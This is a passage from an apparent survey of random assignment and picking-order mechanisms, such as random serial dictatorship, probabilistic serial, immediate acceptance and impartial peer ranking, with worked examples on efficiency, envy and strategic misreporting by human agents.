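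A planner who knew the rankings could solve this by drawing only from the 16 orders in which the first two agents come from different pairs. The agents could also get exactly the improved lotteries from random serial dictatorship by lying together, with Eve and Fay reporting a, c, d, b and Gus and Hal reporting b, c, d, a. No group can manipulate a serial dictatorship whose order it knows, but a group can gain here by agreeing on its lies before the draw. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, cites a 2016 proof by Sophie Bade that groups can manipulate every symmetric lottery rule with efficient outcomes.

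### The probabilistic serial rule

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed another rule, probabilistic serial, which computes the chances directly. Each object is a loaf of bread, and all the agents eat at a speed of one loaf per hour. Everyone starts on her favourite and moves to her favourite among the remaining loaves whenever one runs out. After an hour, the share of each loaf that an agent has eaten is her chance of getting that object. With the four agents above, it works like this:

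1. Eve and Fay eat a while Gus and Hal eat b. Both loaves run out after half an hour, and each agent has eaten half a loaf.
2. All four move to c, which lasts another quarter of an hour. Each eats a quarter of it.
3. All four eat d for the last quarter of an hour, and again each gets a quarter.

The result is the improved set of lotteries. The planner still has to turn these chances into actual allocations, which is always possible by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann. Here she can toss one coin to decide whether Eve or Fay gets a, another to decide whether Gus or Hal gets b, and a third to divide c and d between the two losers.

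Under probabilistic serial, there is also no envy before the draw. Each agent always eats the best loaf left by her own ranking, so no other agent can build up a lottery that is better by that ranking. In the running example, Ann has a 1/2 chance of a and a 1/4 chance each of b and c. Ben has a 1/2 chance each of a and c, and Cal has a 3/4 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c. Ann and Cal now have the same chance of getting a or b, and Ann has the better chance of a.

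However, Cal can now gain by lying. If Cal claims to rank a first and b second, all three agents start by eating a, which runs out after 20 minutes. Cal and Ann then share b while Ben eats c. Cal ends up with a 1/3 chance of a, a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c. The lie lowers Cal's chance of c from 1/4 to 1/6 because Cal eats some of a before turning to b, for which Ann is the only competitor. Cal benefits if he likes a nearly as much as b. Under random serial dictatorship, the same lie would only replace some of Cal's chance of b with a chance of a.

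| | Random serial dictatorship | Probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient after the draw | Always | Always |
| Ordinally efficient | Not always, with four or more agents | Always |
| Envy before the draw | Possible, but nobody's lottery dominates the envier's own | None |
| Gain from lying | Never | Possible, but never a lottery that dominates the honest one |

### What no lottery can combine

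Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents, no rule can be ordinally efficient and strategy-proof while treating equals equally. With three agents, random serial dictatorship has all three properties. The impossibility result assumes that agents may have any ranking.

Even if efficiency is required only after the draw, it is incompatible with strategy-proofness and envy-freeness before the draw. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) cite this result, due to Alexander Nesterov, in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*. Basteck and Ehlers (2023) show in *Strategy-proof and envy-free random assignment* that a requirement weaker than efficiency also leads to a conflict. In general, a strategy-proof and envy-free rule can't guarantee that everyone gets her favourite when all the favourites are different.

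How much efficiency a planner gives up by choosing a strategy-proof rule depends on the number of agents, objects and copies of each object. Manea proves that as the number of agents and distinct objects grows, the share of cases in which random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient falls to zero. The result does not measure how large the possible improvements are. Che and Kojima found in 2008 that random serial dictatorship and probabilistic serial converge when there are many copies of each object, as with seats at large schools, so the loss becomes small. Manea reports that Parag Pathak, using data from New York's school assignment, found that about 50% of students would have better lotteries under probabilistic serial and about 6% under random serial dictatorship. For the rest, neither lottery dominated the other.

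Neither rule takes account of how strongly agents prefer one object to another. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal all rank a, b, c, so that both rules give everyone a 1/3 chance of each object. Ann values the objects at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other two value them at 1, 0.3 and 0. If Ann took b for certain and Ben and Cal tossed a coin for a, Ann's expected value would rise from 0.63 to 0.9 and theirs from 0.43 to 0.5. Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2025), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, point out that ordinal efficiency guarantees efficiency only for some of the values consistent with the rankings. They show that the worst-case loss from using only rankings and treating equals equally becomes as large as possible as the number of agents grows.

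### How large the envy before the draw can be

Connor and colleagues showed in July 2026 that the envy-ratio of random serial dictatorship is exactly √2, or about 1.414. Ann's envy-ratio towards Cal is the expected value to Ann of Cal's object divided by the expected value to Ann of her own. A ratio of 1 or less means no envy. The envy-ratio of a rule is the highest ratio between any two agents in any problem, and it measures how far the rule can be from envy-free. The result holds for all non-negative values, provided each agent values at least one object above zero and gets at most one object. The numbers of agents and objects may differ.

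In the running example, the ratio approaches 5/4 if c is worthless to Ann and b is worth almost as much to her as a. The ratio depends on where zero lies on her scale of values. If c were worth half as much as a, the ratio would be only 1.1, even though her ranking would be the same.

The ratio can't exceed 2. Every order with Ann ahead of Cal has a counterpart in which the two trade places. When Ann is ahead, she gets an object worth v to her, and Cal's is worth at most v to her because she could have taken it. When Cal is ahead, Cal chooses from the same set Ann had in the other order, so Cal's object is again worth at most v to Ann. Over the two orders, Cal's objects are worth at most 2v to Ann, and her own are worth at least v.

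To get down to √2, the proof also has to count what Ann receives when she is behind. Connor and colleagues fix the order of all the other agents and first imagine that Ann and Cal are absent. After some number t of the others have picked, let x(t) be the value to Ann of the best object left, and y(t) the value of the second best. They then put one of the two back in after i of the others have picked and the other after j, with i no larger than j, and compare the two ways of doing so:

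- If Ann is ahead, she gets x(i). If she is behind, she gets at least y(j), because Cal's presence costs her at most one of the objects that would otherwise be left.
- If Cal, when ahead, takes the object Ann would have taken, Cal's two objects are together worth no more to Ann than her own two.
- If Cal takes something else, Ann's two objects are worth at least x(i) + y(j) to her, and Cal's are worth at most y(i) + x(j).

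Cal can therefore come out ahead only if the difference in value between Ann's best and second-best remaining objects is larger after j picks than after i. Summing over all i and j gives an upper bound on the ratio. By convexity, this bound is highest when Ann values every object at 0 or 1. Let p be the share of stages with at least two objects of value 1 left, among the stages with at least one left. The bound is at most 1 + 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p²), which reaches its maximum of √2 when p = √2 − 1.

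Michal Feldman and colleagues had already found problems whose ratios come arbitrarily close to √2, so the bound can't be improved. A simplified version replaces Ben with a large crowd who all share his tastes. There is one b, and there are enough copies of a for about 41% of the crowd. The rest settle for copies of c, which is worthless to Ann and Cal. Cal tries to take b, which the crowd doesn't want, and gets something good about 83% of the time. Ann tries to take a, but if the copies have run out, Cal has often taken b already, so she gets something good only about 59% of the time.

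### What singles out random serial dictatorship

When there are as many objects as agents, random serial dictatorship produces each allocation with the same probability as dealing out the objects at random and letting the agents trade. In the trading, each agent points to the owner of her favourite remaining object. Whenever the pointers form a loop, everyone in it takes her favourite and leaves. Donald Knuth, and independently Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, proved this equivalence in the 1990s. In the running example, the six possible deals lead to the same three allocations as the six picking orders, and just as often.

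In 2020, Bade generalized this result to every deterministic rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy. If the planner makes such a rule fair by assigning agents to its roles at random, the result is random serial dictatorship, whichever rule the planner started from. The theorem leaves open whether lottery rules built in some other way could do as well.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that with three agents and three objects, random serial dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that has efficient outcomes and treats equals equally. Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, constructed other such rules for five or more agents and five or more objects. This disproved economists' long-held suspicion that random serial dictatorship was the only such rule in general. Ben Zaquen and Holzman then worked out every remaining case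 with at least two agents and two objects, assuming that everyone prefers any object to none.

| Agents | Objects | Is random serial dictatorship the only such rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Any number | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Any other number | No |
| 5 or more | Any number | No |

Stronger conditions do single out random serial dictatorship in problems of any size. In *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, Pycia and Troyan (2024) replace strategy-proofness with obvious strategy-proofness and require that nothing changes when two agents swap roles. When there are as many objects as agents, the only mechanisms that still qualify are random serial dictatorship and those that always give the same chances as it does. The theorem concerns how agents play as well as what they get, so it applies when they pick live but not when they submit rankings.

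Basteck's alternative covers submitted rankings too. His condition, probabilistic monotonicity, requires that an allocation's probability not fall when rankings change, provided that no agent moves an object from below the one she receives in that allocation to above it. Random serial dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with efficient outcomes and equal treatment. Strategy-proofness and a form of non-bossiness that applies to each object separately can together replace probabilistic monotonicity in this result. The form of non-bossiness matters, because Ben Zaquen and Holzman find that adding a non-bossiness condition to the original three isn't enough to single out random serial dictatorship in large problems.

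Random serial dictatorship is still a reasonable choice despite the rules that Basteck and Ehlers discovered, because they also prove that no strategy-proof rule satisfying bounded invariance can improve on it for everyone. Bounded invariance requires that changes in the lower part of an agent's ranking don't affect anyone's chances of getting the objects that agent ranks above that part.

### When the objects are places in a queue

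If the objects are places in a queue, the allocation is an order of the agents. When everyone wants to be served as early as possible, all the rankings are the same. Both rules then give each of n agents a 1/n chance of each place, and every outcome leaves the same amount of envy. The problem is more interesting when agents have deadlines, arrival times or preferred times, because their rankings can then differ.

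Suppose there are three slots, and everyone prefers earlier ones. Ann and Dan can use only the first two, while Ben and Cal can use all three. Under random serial dictatorship, Ben and Cal pick first and second in one draw out of six, and the third slot stays empty. Ann and Dan also pick first and second in one draw out of six, which leaves one slot for Ben and Cal, so Ben and Cal each have a 1/12 chance overall of getting nothing. Under probabilistic serial, all four share the first two slots equally, and then Ben and Cal share the third. This guarantees Ben and Cal a slot and leaves Ann and Dan's chances unchanged.

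*A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (Sethuraman and Ye, 2014) cites a theorem of Bogomolnaia and Moulin that when agents differ only in which slots they find unacceptable, probabilistic serial is the only rule that is ordinally efficient and strategy-proof and treats equals equally. The impossibility of combining these properties with four or more agents disappears because nobody can pretend to prefer a later slot to an earlier one. Sethuraman and Ye show that the impossibility returns if agents may be indifferent between some slots.

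The choice between the two rules matters less when jobs have arrival times instead of deadlines. *On slots' scheduling* (2023) considers jobs that arrive on different dates and whose owners want them done as soon as possible. Both rules are then efficient, fair and strategy-proof. Random serial dictatorship no longer wastes slots, because a slot stays empty only if nobody is waiting for it, whatever order is drawn.

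Agents may also want a particular time rather than the earliest one. *Computational aspects of assigning agents to a line* (Aziz, Hougaard and colleagues, 2016) studies agents who each have a target slot and want to be as close to it as possible. The paper gives a fast algorithm for the utilitarian goal of minimizing the total gap between slots and targets, considers assignments that spread the gaps more equally, and extends the approach to lotteries.

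Picking in turn can miss the utilitarian goal. Suppose there are four slots, and Ann's target is 1, Ben's and Cal's are both 2, and Dee's is 3. They pick in the order Cal, Dee, Ben, Ann. Cal and Dee get their targets, Ben takes slot 1 and Ann is left with slot 4, so the total gap is 4. This outcome is efficient, since Ben prefers slot 1 to slot 4, but swapping his slot with Ann's would reduce the total to 2, the minimum.

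A lottery can reach this minimum every time without creating envy before the draw. In one such lottery, Ann gets slot 1 and a coin toss decides whether Ben or Cal gets slot 2. A second toss divides slots 3 and 4 between Dee and the loser of the first. Ann's expected gap is 0, Dee's is 1/2, and Ben's and Cal's are 3/4 each. Ben would expect a gap of 1 with Ann's slot and 3/2 with Dee's lottery, while Dee would expect 2 with Ann's slot and 3/4 with Ben's or Cal's lottery. If agents care only about their expected gap, nobody wants to trade lotteries.

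## Computing the order from the agents' own rankings

A planner who fixes the order or draws it by lot ignores the agents' preferences. If she collects their rankings first, she can work out the result of each order and use the best one. But this may lead agents to misreport their rankings, because the rankings now help to decide when they pick.

### How much the order can matter

Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First*, study what they call the price of the assignment of agents to positions. They give each agent points according to how highly she ranks what she receives, and divide the result under the best order by the result under the worst. Their model lets agents take several objects in a row, but the effect is already large with one each. Here is a small version of their construction with four agents and the objects w, x, y and z:

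| | Ranking | Gets if the order is Kit, Lea, Max, Noa | Gets if the order is Lea, Max, Noa, Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit | w, z, x, y | w (1st choice) | z (2nd choice) |
| Lea | w, x, y, z | x (2nd choice) | w (1st choice) |
| Max | x, w, y, z | y (3rd choice) | x (1st choice) |
| Noa | y, w, x, z | z (4th choice) | y (1st choice) |
| Cases of envy | | 6 | 1 |

When Kit goes first, he takes Lea's favourite, so Lea takes Max's and Max takes Noa's. If Kit goes last instead, he gets an item one place lower in his ranking, and everyone else gets their first choice.

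Suppose a first choice is worth four points, a second choice three, and so on. The total rises from 10 to 15, a ratio of 1.5, and the worst-off agent's score rises from 1 to 3. The same construction with ten agents gives ratios of 1.8 for the total and 9 for the worst-off agent. As the number of agents grows, the first ratio approaches 2 and the second grows without limit.

A ratio near 2 between point totals can correspond to a much larger difference in envy. With n agents and n objects, an agent's points are n minus the number of agents she envies, so the total is n² minus the total envy. For ten agents, a total of 55 means 45 cases of envy, while a total of 99 means only one.

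These are extreme cases. With three agents and all rankings equally likely, a fixed order leaves 4/3 cases of envy on average and the best order leaves 13/12, which is 19% less.

### Finding the order with the least envy

A planner doesn't need to try every order. With as many objects as agents, an agent who gets her third choice envies exactly two people, whoever they are. Madathil and colleagues use this to turn all three of their measures of envy into matching problems that a computer can solve quickly:

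- To minimize total envy, the planner gives each possible pairing of an agent and an object a cost, equal to the object's place in the agent's ranking minus one, and finds the cheapest allocation.
- To keep every agent's envy to at most k, she checks whether everyone can have one of their top k + 1 objects.
- To minimize the number of envious agents, she hands out as many first choices as possible.

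If the allocation is efficient, the planner can then read an order off it. An allocation with the least total envy is always efficient, but one that minimizes another measure may not be. In the running example of Ann (a, b, c), Ben (a, c, b) and Cal (b, a, c), nobody envies more than one person if Ann gets b, Ben gets c and Cal gets a. No order produces this allocation, because Ann and Cal would both gain by swapping. The planner can avoid the problem by using total envy to break ties on her preferred measure.

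The best order can also depend on the measure. In an example from Madathil and colleagues, Pia and Quin both rank the objects 1, 2, 3, 4, Rob ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1 and Sue ranks them 3, 4, 1, 2. If they pick in the order Pia, Rob, Sue, Quin, then Quin envies all three others and nobody else is envious. If they pick in the order Pia, Quin, Rob, Sue, then Quin, Rob and Sue each envy one agent. Total envy is three in both cases, so the planner has to decide whether it is worse for one agent to envy three others or for three agents to envy one each.

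If there are more objects than agents, the amount of envy depends on which objects stay unassigned. Madathil and colleagues show that minimizing the number of envious agents or the largest envy of any agent is then NP-complete. They leave open whether minimizing total envy is equally hard.

Avoiding envy can also leave many agents worse off when there are spare objects. If ten agents share 19 houses and all of them like the same nine and dislike the rest, the only way to avoid envy is to give everyone a house they dislike. Any picking order would give nine of them a house they like.

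### Finding the order with the highest total value

The agents' rankings aren't always enough to choose between orders. *Welfare-Optimal Serial Dictatorships have Polynomial Query Complexity* (Caragiannis, Mehlhorn and Rathi, 2024) gives an example with two agents, here called Ida and Joe. Ida values object a at 9 and b at 1, while Joe values a at 10 and b at 8. Both prefer a, so either order leaves one agent envious. But the total value is 17 if Ida picks first and only 11 if Joe does.

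The planner needs numbers to see this. *Optimizing over Serial Dictatorships* (Caragiannis and Rathi, 2022) introduces a model in which she starts with no information and gets it by making queries. Each query names an agent and a sequence of other agents who pick first, and the answer is the value of the best object that agent would then get. The planner wants to find an order with the highest total value using few queries. Such an order always matches the best total value of any allocation, because at least one allocation with that value is efficient.

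Caragiannis and Rathi first consider a greedy method. The planner asks each remaining agent how much she values her favorite remaining object, and the agent with the highest answer picks next. This takes at most about n² queries and achieves at least half the highest possible total value. Suppose Ida would get object a in the best allocation but doesn't get it under the greedy order. Either Ida picked something she valued at least as much while a was still there, or another agent took a before her turn. In the second case, that agent valued a at least as much as Ida did, since otherwise Ida would have been called first. Each pick can make up for at most two such losses, one for the agent who picked and one for the object she took. In the example, the greedy method calls Joe first and achieves a total of 11 out of 17.

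The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that always finds the best order. Its queries also reveal which object the agent would take. The planner keeps an estimate of every agent's value for every object and makes sure that no estimate is ever too low. She repeatedly finds the allocation that looks best under these estimates and tries out an order that should produce it. As soon as an agent's answer differs from what she expected, or reveals a value she didn't know, she corrects the estimates and starts again. For Ida and Joe, it works like this:

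1. The planner asks what each agent's favourite is worth. Ida answers 9 for a and Joe answers 10 for a, so b is worth at most 9 to Ida and at most 10 to Joe.
2. She asks Joe what he would take after Ida. He answers b, worth 8, so the order Ida, Joe has a total value of 17.
3. The other allocation could still be worth 10 + 9 = 19, so she tries Joe, Ida. Ida would take b, which turns out to be worth only 1.
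4. No other allocation can now be worth more than 17, so she uses the order Ida, Joe.

If no agent values two objects equally, the planner needs at most about n⁴ queries. She can learn at most n² new values and lower each of the n² estimates at most n times, and finding each correction takes at most n queries. Ties raise the bound to n⁵, because she may also have to learn how each agent breaks them.

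For ten agents without ties, the bound is on the order of 10,000 queries, compared with 3.6 million possible orders. But a list of everyone's values contains only 100 numbers. If agents can write their values down, the planner is better off asking for the list and solving the matching problem directly. The algorithm is more useful when agents can only say what they would choose in a given situation and what it is worth to them.

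The method also relies on honest answers. If Joe claims that a is worth 20 to him, the order Joe, Ida appears to be worth 21, so he goes first and gets an object worth 10 to him instead of 8. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that payments can prevent this. Each agent pays the amount that the others lose because of her stated values. Ida would pay 2 for a, because Joe then gets an object worth 8 to him instead of 10. To get a by lying, Joe would have to pay 8, which is more than the 2 he would gain.

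No payments can ensure that agents report their values truthfully under the greedy method. Suppose an agent values a at slightly more than 1 and b at exactly 1, so she hardly cares which she gets. She may be called first and get a. If she instead valued a at slightly less than 1 and b at 0, she would care a great deal, but another agent could be called before her and take a, leaving her with b. If the extra charge for a were small, she would gain in the second case by reporting the values from the first. If it were large, she would gain in the first case by reporting the values from the second. In any case, a planner who wants to share things out without money can't use payments.

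### How agents can exploit the order rule

An order computed from rankings has the same weakness. Suppose the planner announces that she will use an order that minimises total envy. In the running example, Ann gets a, Ben gets c and Cal gets b, with one case of envy. The planner puts Ann ahead of Ben because Ben's second choice is free, while Ann's is also Cal's favourite.

If Ben reports a, b, c instead of a, c, b, he appears to mind getting c much more. The apparent cases of envy are then:

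| Allocation | With Ben's honest ranking | With Ben's false ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ann a, Ben c, Cal b | 1 | 2 |
| Ann c, Ben a, Cal b | 2 | 2 |
| Ann b, Ben a, Cal c | 3 | 3 |
| Ann a, Ben b, Cal c | 4 | 3 |
| Ann b, Ben c, Cal a | 3 | 4 |
| Ann c, Ben b, Cal a | 5 | 4 |

Two allocations now tie for the least envy. If the planner breaks the tie in Ben's favour, he gets his true favourite, a, and Ann drops from her first choice to her last.

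The planner could break this tie in Ann's favour, but then the rule fails when Ann and Ben swap roles. Suppose Ann's true ranking is a, c, b and Ben's is a, b, c. The rule gives Ben a and Ann c. If Ann reports a, b, c, the planner sees the same three rankings as before, breaks the tie in Ann's favour and gives her a. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the liar then has a 1/2 chance of a and otherwise gets c, which is what an honest report would give. So no rule that always minimizes total envy is strategy-proof with three agents. The same is true of larger groups, because we can add agents who each have a favourite that everyone else ranks last.

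Ben needs to know something about the others to gain from this lie. If Cal's ranking were c, a, b, Ben would get a by being honest, because the planner would see that the alternative was to give him b, his last choice. The false ranking would hide this and produce a tie between giving Ben a and giving him b. The lie helps Ben when the alternative to a is c, but it can hurt him when the alternative is b. Lying is therefore risky for someone who knows little about the others, but people in a small group often know what their colleagues want.

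In a serial dictatorship, an agent's report can't change what is left when her turn comes. A planner who computes the order from the rankings has to preserve this, above all by ensuring that no agent can use her report to move her own turn to her advantage. Chernulich and Yenmez use the same reasoning to show that serial dictatorships in which agents take several objects in a single turn are strategy-proof.

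A planner can still choose the next agent based on what earlier agents took, since those agents have already had their turn. The planner can also use information that agents don't report, such as priorities. Hamdan uses priorities to derive orders that minimize expected justified envy.

### Immediate acceptance

Some procedures compute an order from the rankings without anyone describing them that way. Boston's old school assignment system used one known as immediate acceptance, or the Boston mechanism. It works in rounds:

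1. Every agent applies to her first choice. Each object goes to one of its applicants, and this is final.
2. Every agent who is still without an object applies to her second choice. If it is free, it goes to one of the applicants in this round.
3. The rounds continue down the rankings until everyone has an object.

When several agents apply for the same object in the same round, a tie-breaking list or the object's priorities determine who gets it. The UK's two-pass procedure for medical graduates starts with the same first round but switches to an ordinary serial dictatorship for everyone left.

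Suppose Kit, Lea, Max and Noa use immediate acceptance, with ties broken in that order. In the first round, Kit and Lea apply for w, Max for x and Noa for y. Kit wins w on the tie-break, and Max and Noa get their favourites. Lea applies for x in the second round and y in the third, but both are already taken. She gets z in the fourth round.

The result is the same as in a serial dictatorship in which agents pick in order of the round in which they were accepted. Here, Kit, Max and Noa pick first, in any order, and Lea picks last. In general, an agent who gets her k-th choice in round k applied for each of her better choices in an earlier round and failed to get it, so someone else had it by the end of that round. In the serial dictatorship, all the agents accepted in earlier rounds pick before her. If each of them takes the object they got under immediate acceptance, all her better choices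 are gone at her turn but her own object is still there, so she takes it. The same argument then applies to the next agent. Agents accepted in the same round can pick in any order, because everything they liked better was taken in earlier rounds.

Immediate acceptance is therefore efficient for the reported rankings, as every serial dictatorship is. When there are as many objects as agents, it also minimizes the number of envious agents, because every object that is anyone's first choice goes to someone who ranks it first. In the example, only Lea is envious, but she envies all three other agents. The best order leaves one case of envy, and a serial dictatorship that used the tie-breaking list as its order would leave six.

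The procedure achieves this by letting agents' rankings decide how early they are served, so an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking. Lea wasted her first application on w, which went to Kit. If she pretends that x is her favourite, she competes with Max in the first round and wins, because she is ahead of him on the tie-breaking list. She gets her second choice instead of her last, and Max ends up with z. In the equivalent order, Lea's lie moves her turn from the fourth round to the first.

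An honest agent who fails to get her first choice falls behind everyone who ranked a less popular object first. Agents therefore have reason to rank first an object they can win, and laboratory evidence on the Boston system suggests that most people understand this. An agent at the top of the tie-breaking list never needs to lie, since she wins whatever she applies for first. Those further down have to guess where the others will apply, and may do much worse if they guess badly than if they guess well.

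### When the agents rank one another

A planner might order agents by asking them who deserves to go first, rather than by looking at what they want. For example, colleagues could rank one another by need or by contribution to a project, then pick offices in the resulting order. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, discuss similar rankings for ordering a scientific paper's authors and for ranking job applicants who know each other's field. They point out that people can improve their own position by ranking a strong rival last.

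It isn't enough to stop people from voting for themselves. Suppose four agents each give 2 points to one of the others, 1 to another and 0 to the third:

| | Points to Ann | Points to Ben | Points to Cal | Points to Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's honest vote | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's vote | 1 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Cal's vote | 2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Dee's vote | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

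Ben comes first and Ann second. If Ann gives her 2 points to Dee and nothing to Ben, Ben's total drops to 3 and Ann comes first with the same 4 points as before.

A ranking rule is impartial if no agent's vote can affect her own position. One simple impartial rule is to split the agents into two halves at random, have each half rank the other, and alternate between the two lists. But the two strongest agents can't come first and second if they are in the same half.

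#### What impartiality rules out

*Impartial Rank Aggregation* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) proves that no deterministic impartial rule always ranks one agent above another when everyone ranks them that way.

With two agents, the proof is short. If Ann and Ben both vote for Ann to go first, she must go first. If Ann then switches her vote to Ben, her position can't change, so Ben stays second. If Ben also switches his vote to himself, his position can't change either, so he is still second. But both now vote for Ben to go first, so a rule that respected unanimous comparisons would have to put him first. For larger groups, the proof similarly changes the votes one agent at a time.

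How much can be saved depends on the number of agents:

| Agents | What an impartial rule without chance can do |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | It can't make every position possible for every agent. With three agents, it can produce at most two different orders. |
| 4 | It can make every position possible for every agent, but it can't always adopt an order that everyone submits. |
| 5 or more | It can always adopt an order that everyone submits. |

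Cembrano and colleagues construct a rule for five or more agents that uses only three agents' votes. Each of the three gets a position chosen by the other two, and the three together place everyone else. The hard part is making sure no two agents end up in the same position. The construction shows that an impartial rule can give sensible results when everyone agrees, but a group of fifty might not accept an order that depends on three people's votes.

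With four or more agents, an impartial rule can also guarantee that an agent never drops in the result because someone ranked it higher. Cembrano and colleagues don't know whether such a rule can also allow every complete order as a result.

#### How much accuracy it costs

Kahng and colleagues use randomness to get closer to the results of ordinary voting rules. One such rule is Borda, which gives an agent more points the higher each voter ranks her. They first show that for any impartial rule, there are votes for which some agent has at least a 1/2 chance of landing at least a third of the list away from her Borda position.

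The proof uses votes that are almost perfectly balanced. All the agents would tie under Borda if one agent voted in a certain way, so she can put herself first or last by swapping two adjacent agents on her ballot. An impartial rule can't let her ballot affect her own position, so it can't be close to Borda in both cases.

This shows that impartial rules can give very bad results when a few votes decide the outcome. Kahng and colleagues therefore use a different standard, which is whether the original rule would have given an agent the same position if the votes had been slightly different. They propose two rules that do well by this standard in large groups.

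The first, k-Partite, splits the agents at random into k groups, and each group ranks everyone. An agent usually gets the position that one of the other groups gave her, and otherwise gets a more or less random one. The error shrinks slowly as the number of agents grows. The bound that Kahng and colleagues prove guarantees nothing for fewer than about 840 agents, because it allows an error of 100%.

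The second, Committee, draws k agents at random to judge everyone. To avoid clashes, it reserves a separate set of positions for each member. With nine agents and a committee of three, the first member can have position 1, 4 or 7, the second 2, 5 or 8, and the third 3, 6 or 9. If the other two members think the first belongs in fifth place, she gets position 4, the nearest one reserved for her. The committee then ranks the remaining six agents, who fill the open positions. This rule introduces some error in people's positions but stays closer to the actual votes.

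In simulations with 8 to 40 agents, the results were much better than these guarantees. Kahng and colleagues generated votes as noisy copies of a true ranking and counted how often each rule's result agreed with the voters about the order of a pair of agents. They compared this count with that of the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes. Both rules and the simple split into halves came close to the Kemeny ranking's count, and all three improved with more agents. K-Partite was the least consistent because it sometimes gives an agent a random position. For comparison, a random order would get about 65% of the Kemeny ranking's agreements at one of the noise levels they tested.

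The simulated voters are honest and differ only by chance, so these results provide little evidence about groups with factions or friendships. An impartial rule prevents Ann's vote from affecting her own position, but she can still promote her friends.

A planner may only need to decide who picks in the first group, not the whole order. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) measures the loss in such problems by comparing the total score of the agents selected with the highest total possible. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) study rules that select up to k agents by nomination, starting with a prediction of who will get the most nominations. If the prediction is right, their rule falls short of the best possible result by an amount on the order of 1/k. If it is wrong, the rule still guarantees about 63% of the best possible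 result when k is large. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), another method, PeerNomination, gains accuracy by not requiring an exact number of winners.

#### Why an impartial ranking may still be unsafe

Impartiality makes sense for a prize or a place on a list of authors, where people care mainly about their own position. In a picking order, they also care who picks before them. Suppose Ann is sure to pick second in the running example. If Ben picks first, he takes a and Ann gets b. If Cal picks first, he takes b and Ann gets a. So Ann should vote for Cal to go first, whatever she thinks of his merits.

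Kahng and colleagues consider a stronger condition, under which an agent can't affect which agents are ranked above her. They find that rules satisfying it can't approximate Borda well, at least if they choose at random among deterministic rules that also satisfy it. Yet even this condition doesn't prevent manipulation of a picking order. If Cal always picks last, his vote can't change who is ahead of him, so the condition holds for him. But he gets b if Ann picks before Ben and c if Ben picks before Ann, so if his vote can decide their order, he has a reason to vote for Ann.

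To be safe from manipulation, a planner would have to make sure that an agent's vote affects neither her own position nor the order of the agents ahead of her. Her vote can still affect the order of the agents behind her if she doesn't care what they get, because she will already have taken her object when they pick.

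## Letting earlier picks and nominations set the order

Once an agent has taken her object, she no longer cares who picks next. A planner can therefore let each pick influence the rest of the order without giving anyone a reason to lie. In a sequential dictatorship, the planner fixes who picks first and announces in advance a rule that determines each later picker based on who has taken what. As in a serial dictatorship, every agent picks once and takes her favourite remaining object.

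Suppose Ben picks first. If he takes a, Cal picks next, and otherwise Ann does. Ann ranks the objects a, b, c and Cal ranks them b, a, c, as before.

| Ben takes | Second pick | Third pick | Cases of envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Cal takes b | Ann takes c | 2 |
| b | Ann takes a | Cal takes c | 2 |
| c | Ann takes a | Cal takes b | 0 |

A planner might choose this rule if she expected Ann to like a best and Cal to like b best, because the second turn always goes to someone whose favourite is still available. If Ben is equally likely to want each object, the rule leaves 4/3 cases of envy on average, while either fixed order with Ben first leaves 5/3. The planner has to base her expectation on something other than Ann's and Cal's reports, or they could influence when they pick.

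Without such knowledge, this flexibility doesn't reduce envy. If all rankings are independent and equally likely, the planner can't infer from earlier picks what the other agents want, so every sequential dictatorship leaves as much envy on average as a fixed order.

With three agents and three objects, there are 24 sequential dictatorships, six of which are fixed orders. With four of each, there are 1,327,104, and only 24 are fixed orders.

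### Why they stay efficient and safe from manipulation

For any given rankings, the agents end up picking in some order, and a serial dictatorship with that order would produce the same allocation, so the allocation is efficient.

An agent's report doesn't affect when her turn comes or what is left by then, so she can't gain by lying. Groups can't gain either, and the proof for a fixed order still works. Before the first pick that a group's lies change, every pick is the same as under truthful reports, so the same agent has the turn at that pick in both cases.

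This argument works only if the order depends solely on the objects agents take. In the bossy rule described earlier, Ben's second choice decided whether Ann or Cal went next, so he could help Cal without making himself worse off. In the sequential dictatorship above, Ben can help Ann by taking c instead of a, but he then has to keep c.

### Their place among the group strategy-proof rules

In 2017, Marek Pycia and Utku Ünver described every efficient and group strategy-proof rule for agents who take one object each, and called these rules trading cycles mechanisms. At each stage, some agent controls each remaining object, and agents trade these objects in cycles. An agent who controls an object usually owns it, so she can keep it or trade it. When she leaves with one object, control of her others passes to agents who remain.

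*Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (Root and Ahn, 2020) summarizes how Pycia and Ünver built on a large class of ownership-based rules that Pápai described in 2000. Pycia and Ünver's class also includes "brokers", who can trade an object but not simply keep it, and an arrangement called a braid, which can arise when exactly three agents remain.

Sequential dictatorships are the trading cycles mechanisms in which, at each stage, one agent owns everything that is left. Feng and Coreno show that they are the only trading cycles mechanisms that satisfy pairwise tie-breaking, the weaker form of fair treatment of equals introduced earlier. It requires that when two agents report the same ranking, that ranking does not affect which of them does better, though other agents' reports may. Sequential dictatorships satisfy this condition because the other agents' picks determine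 which of the two picks first. Trading from ownership violates it, as in the earlier example where Ann owns a and Ben owns b.

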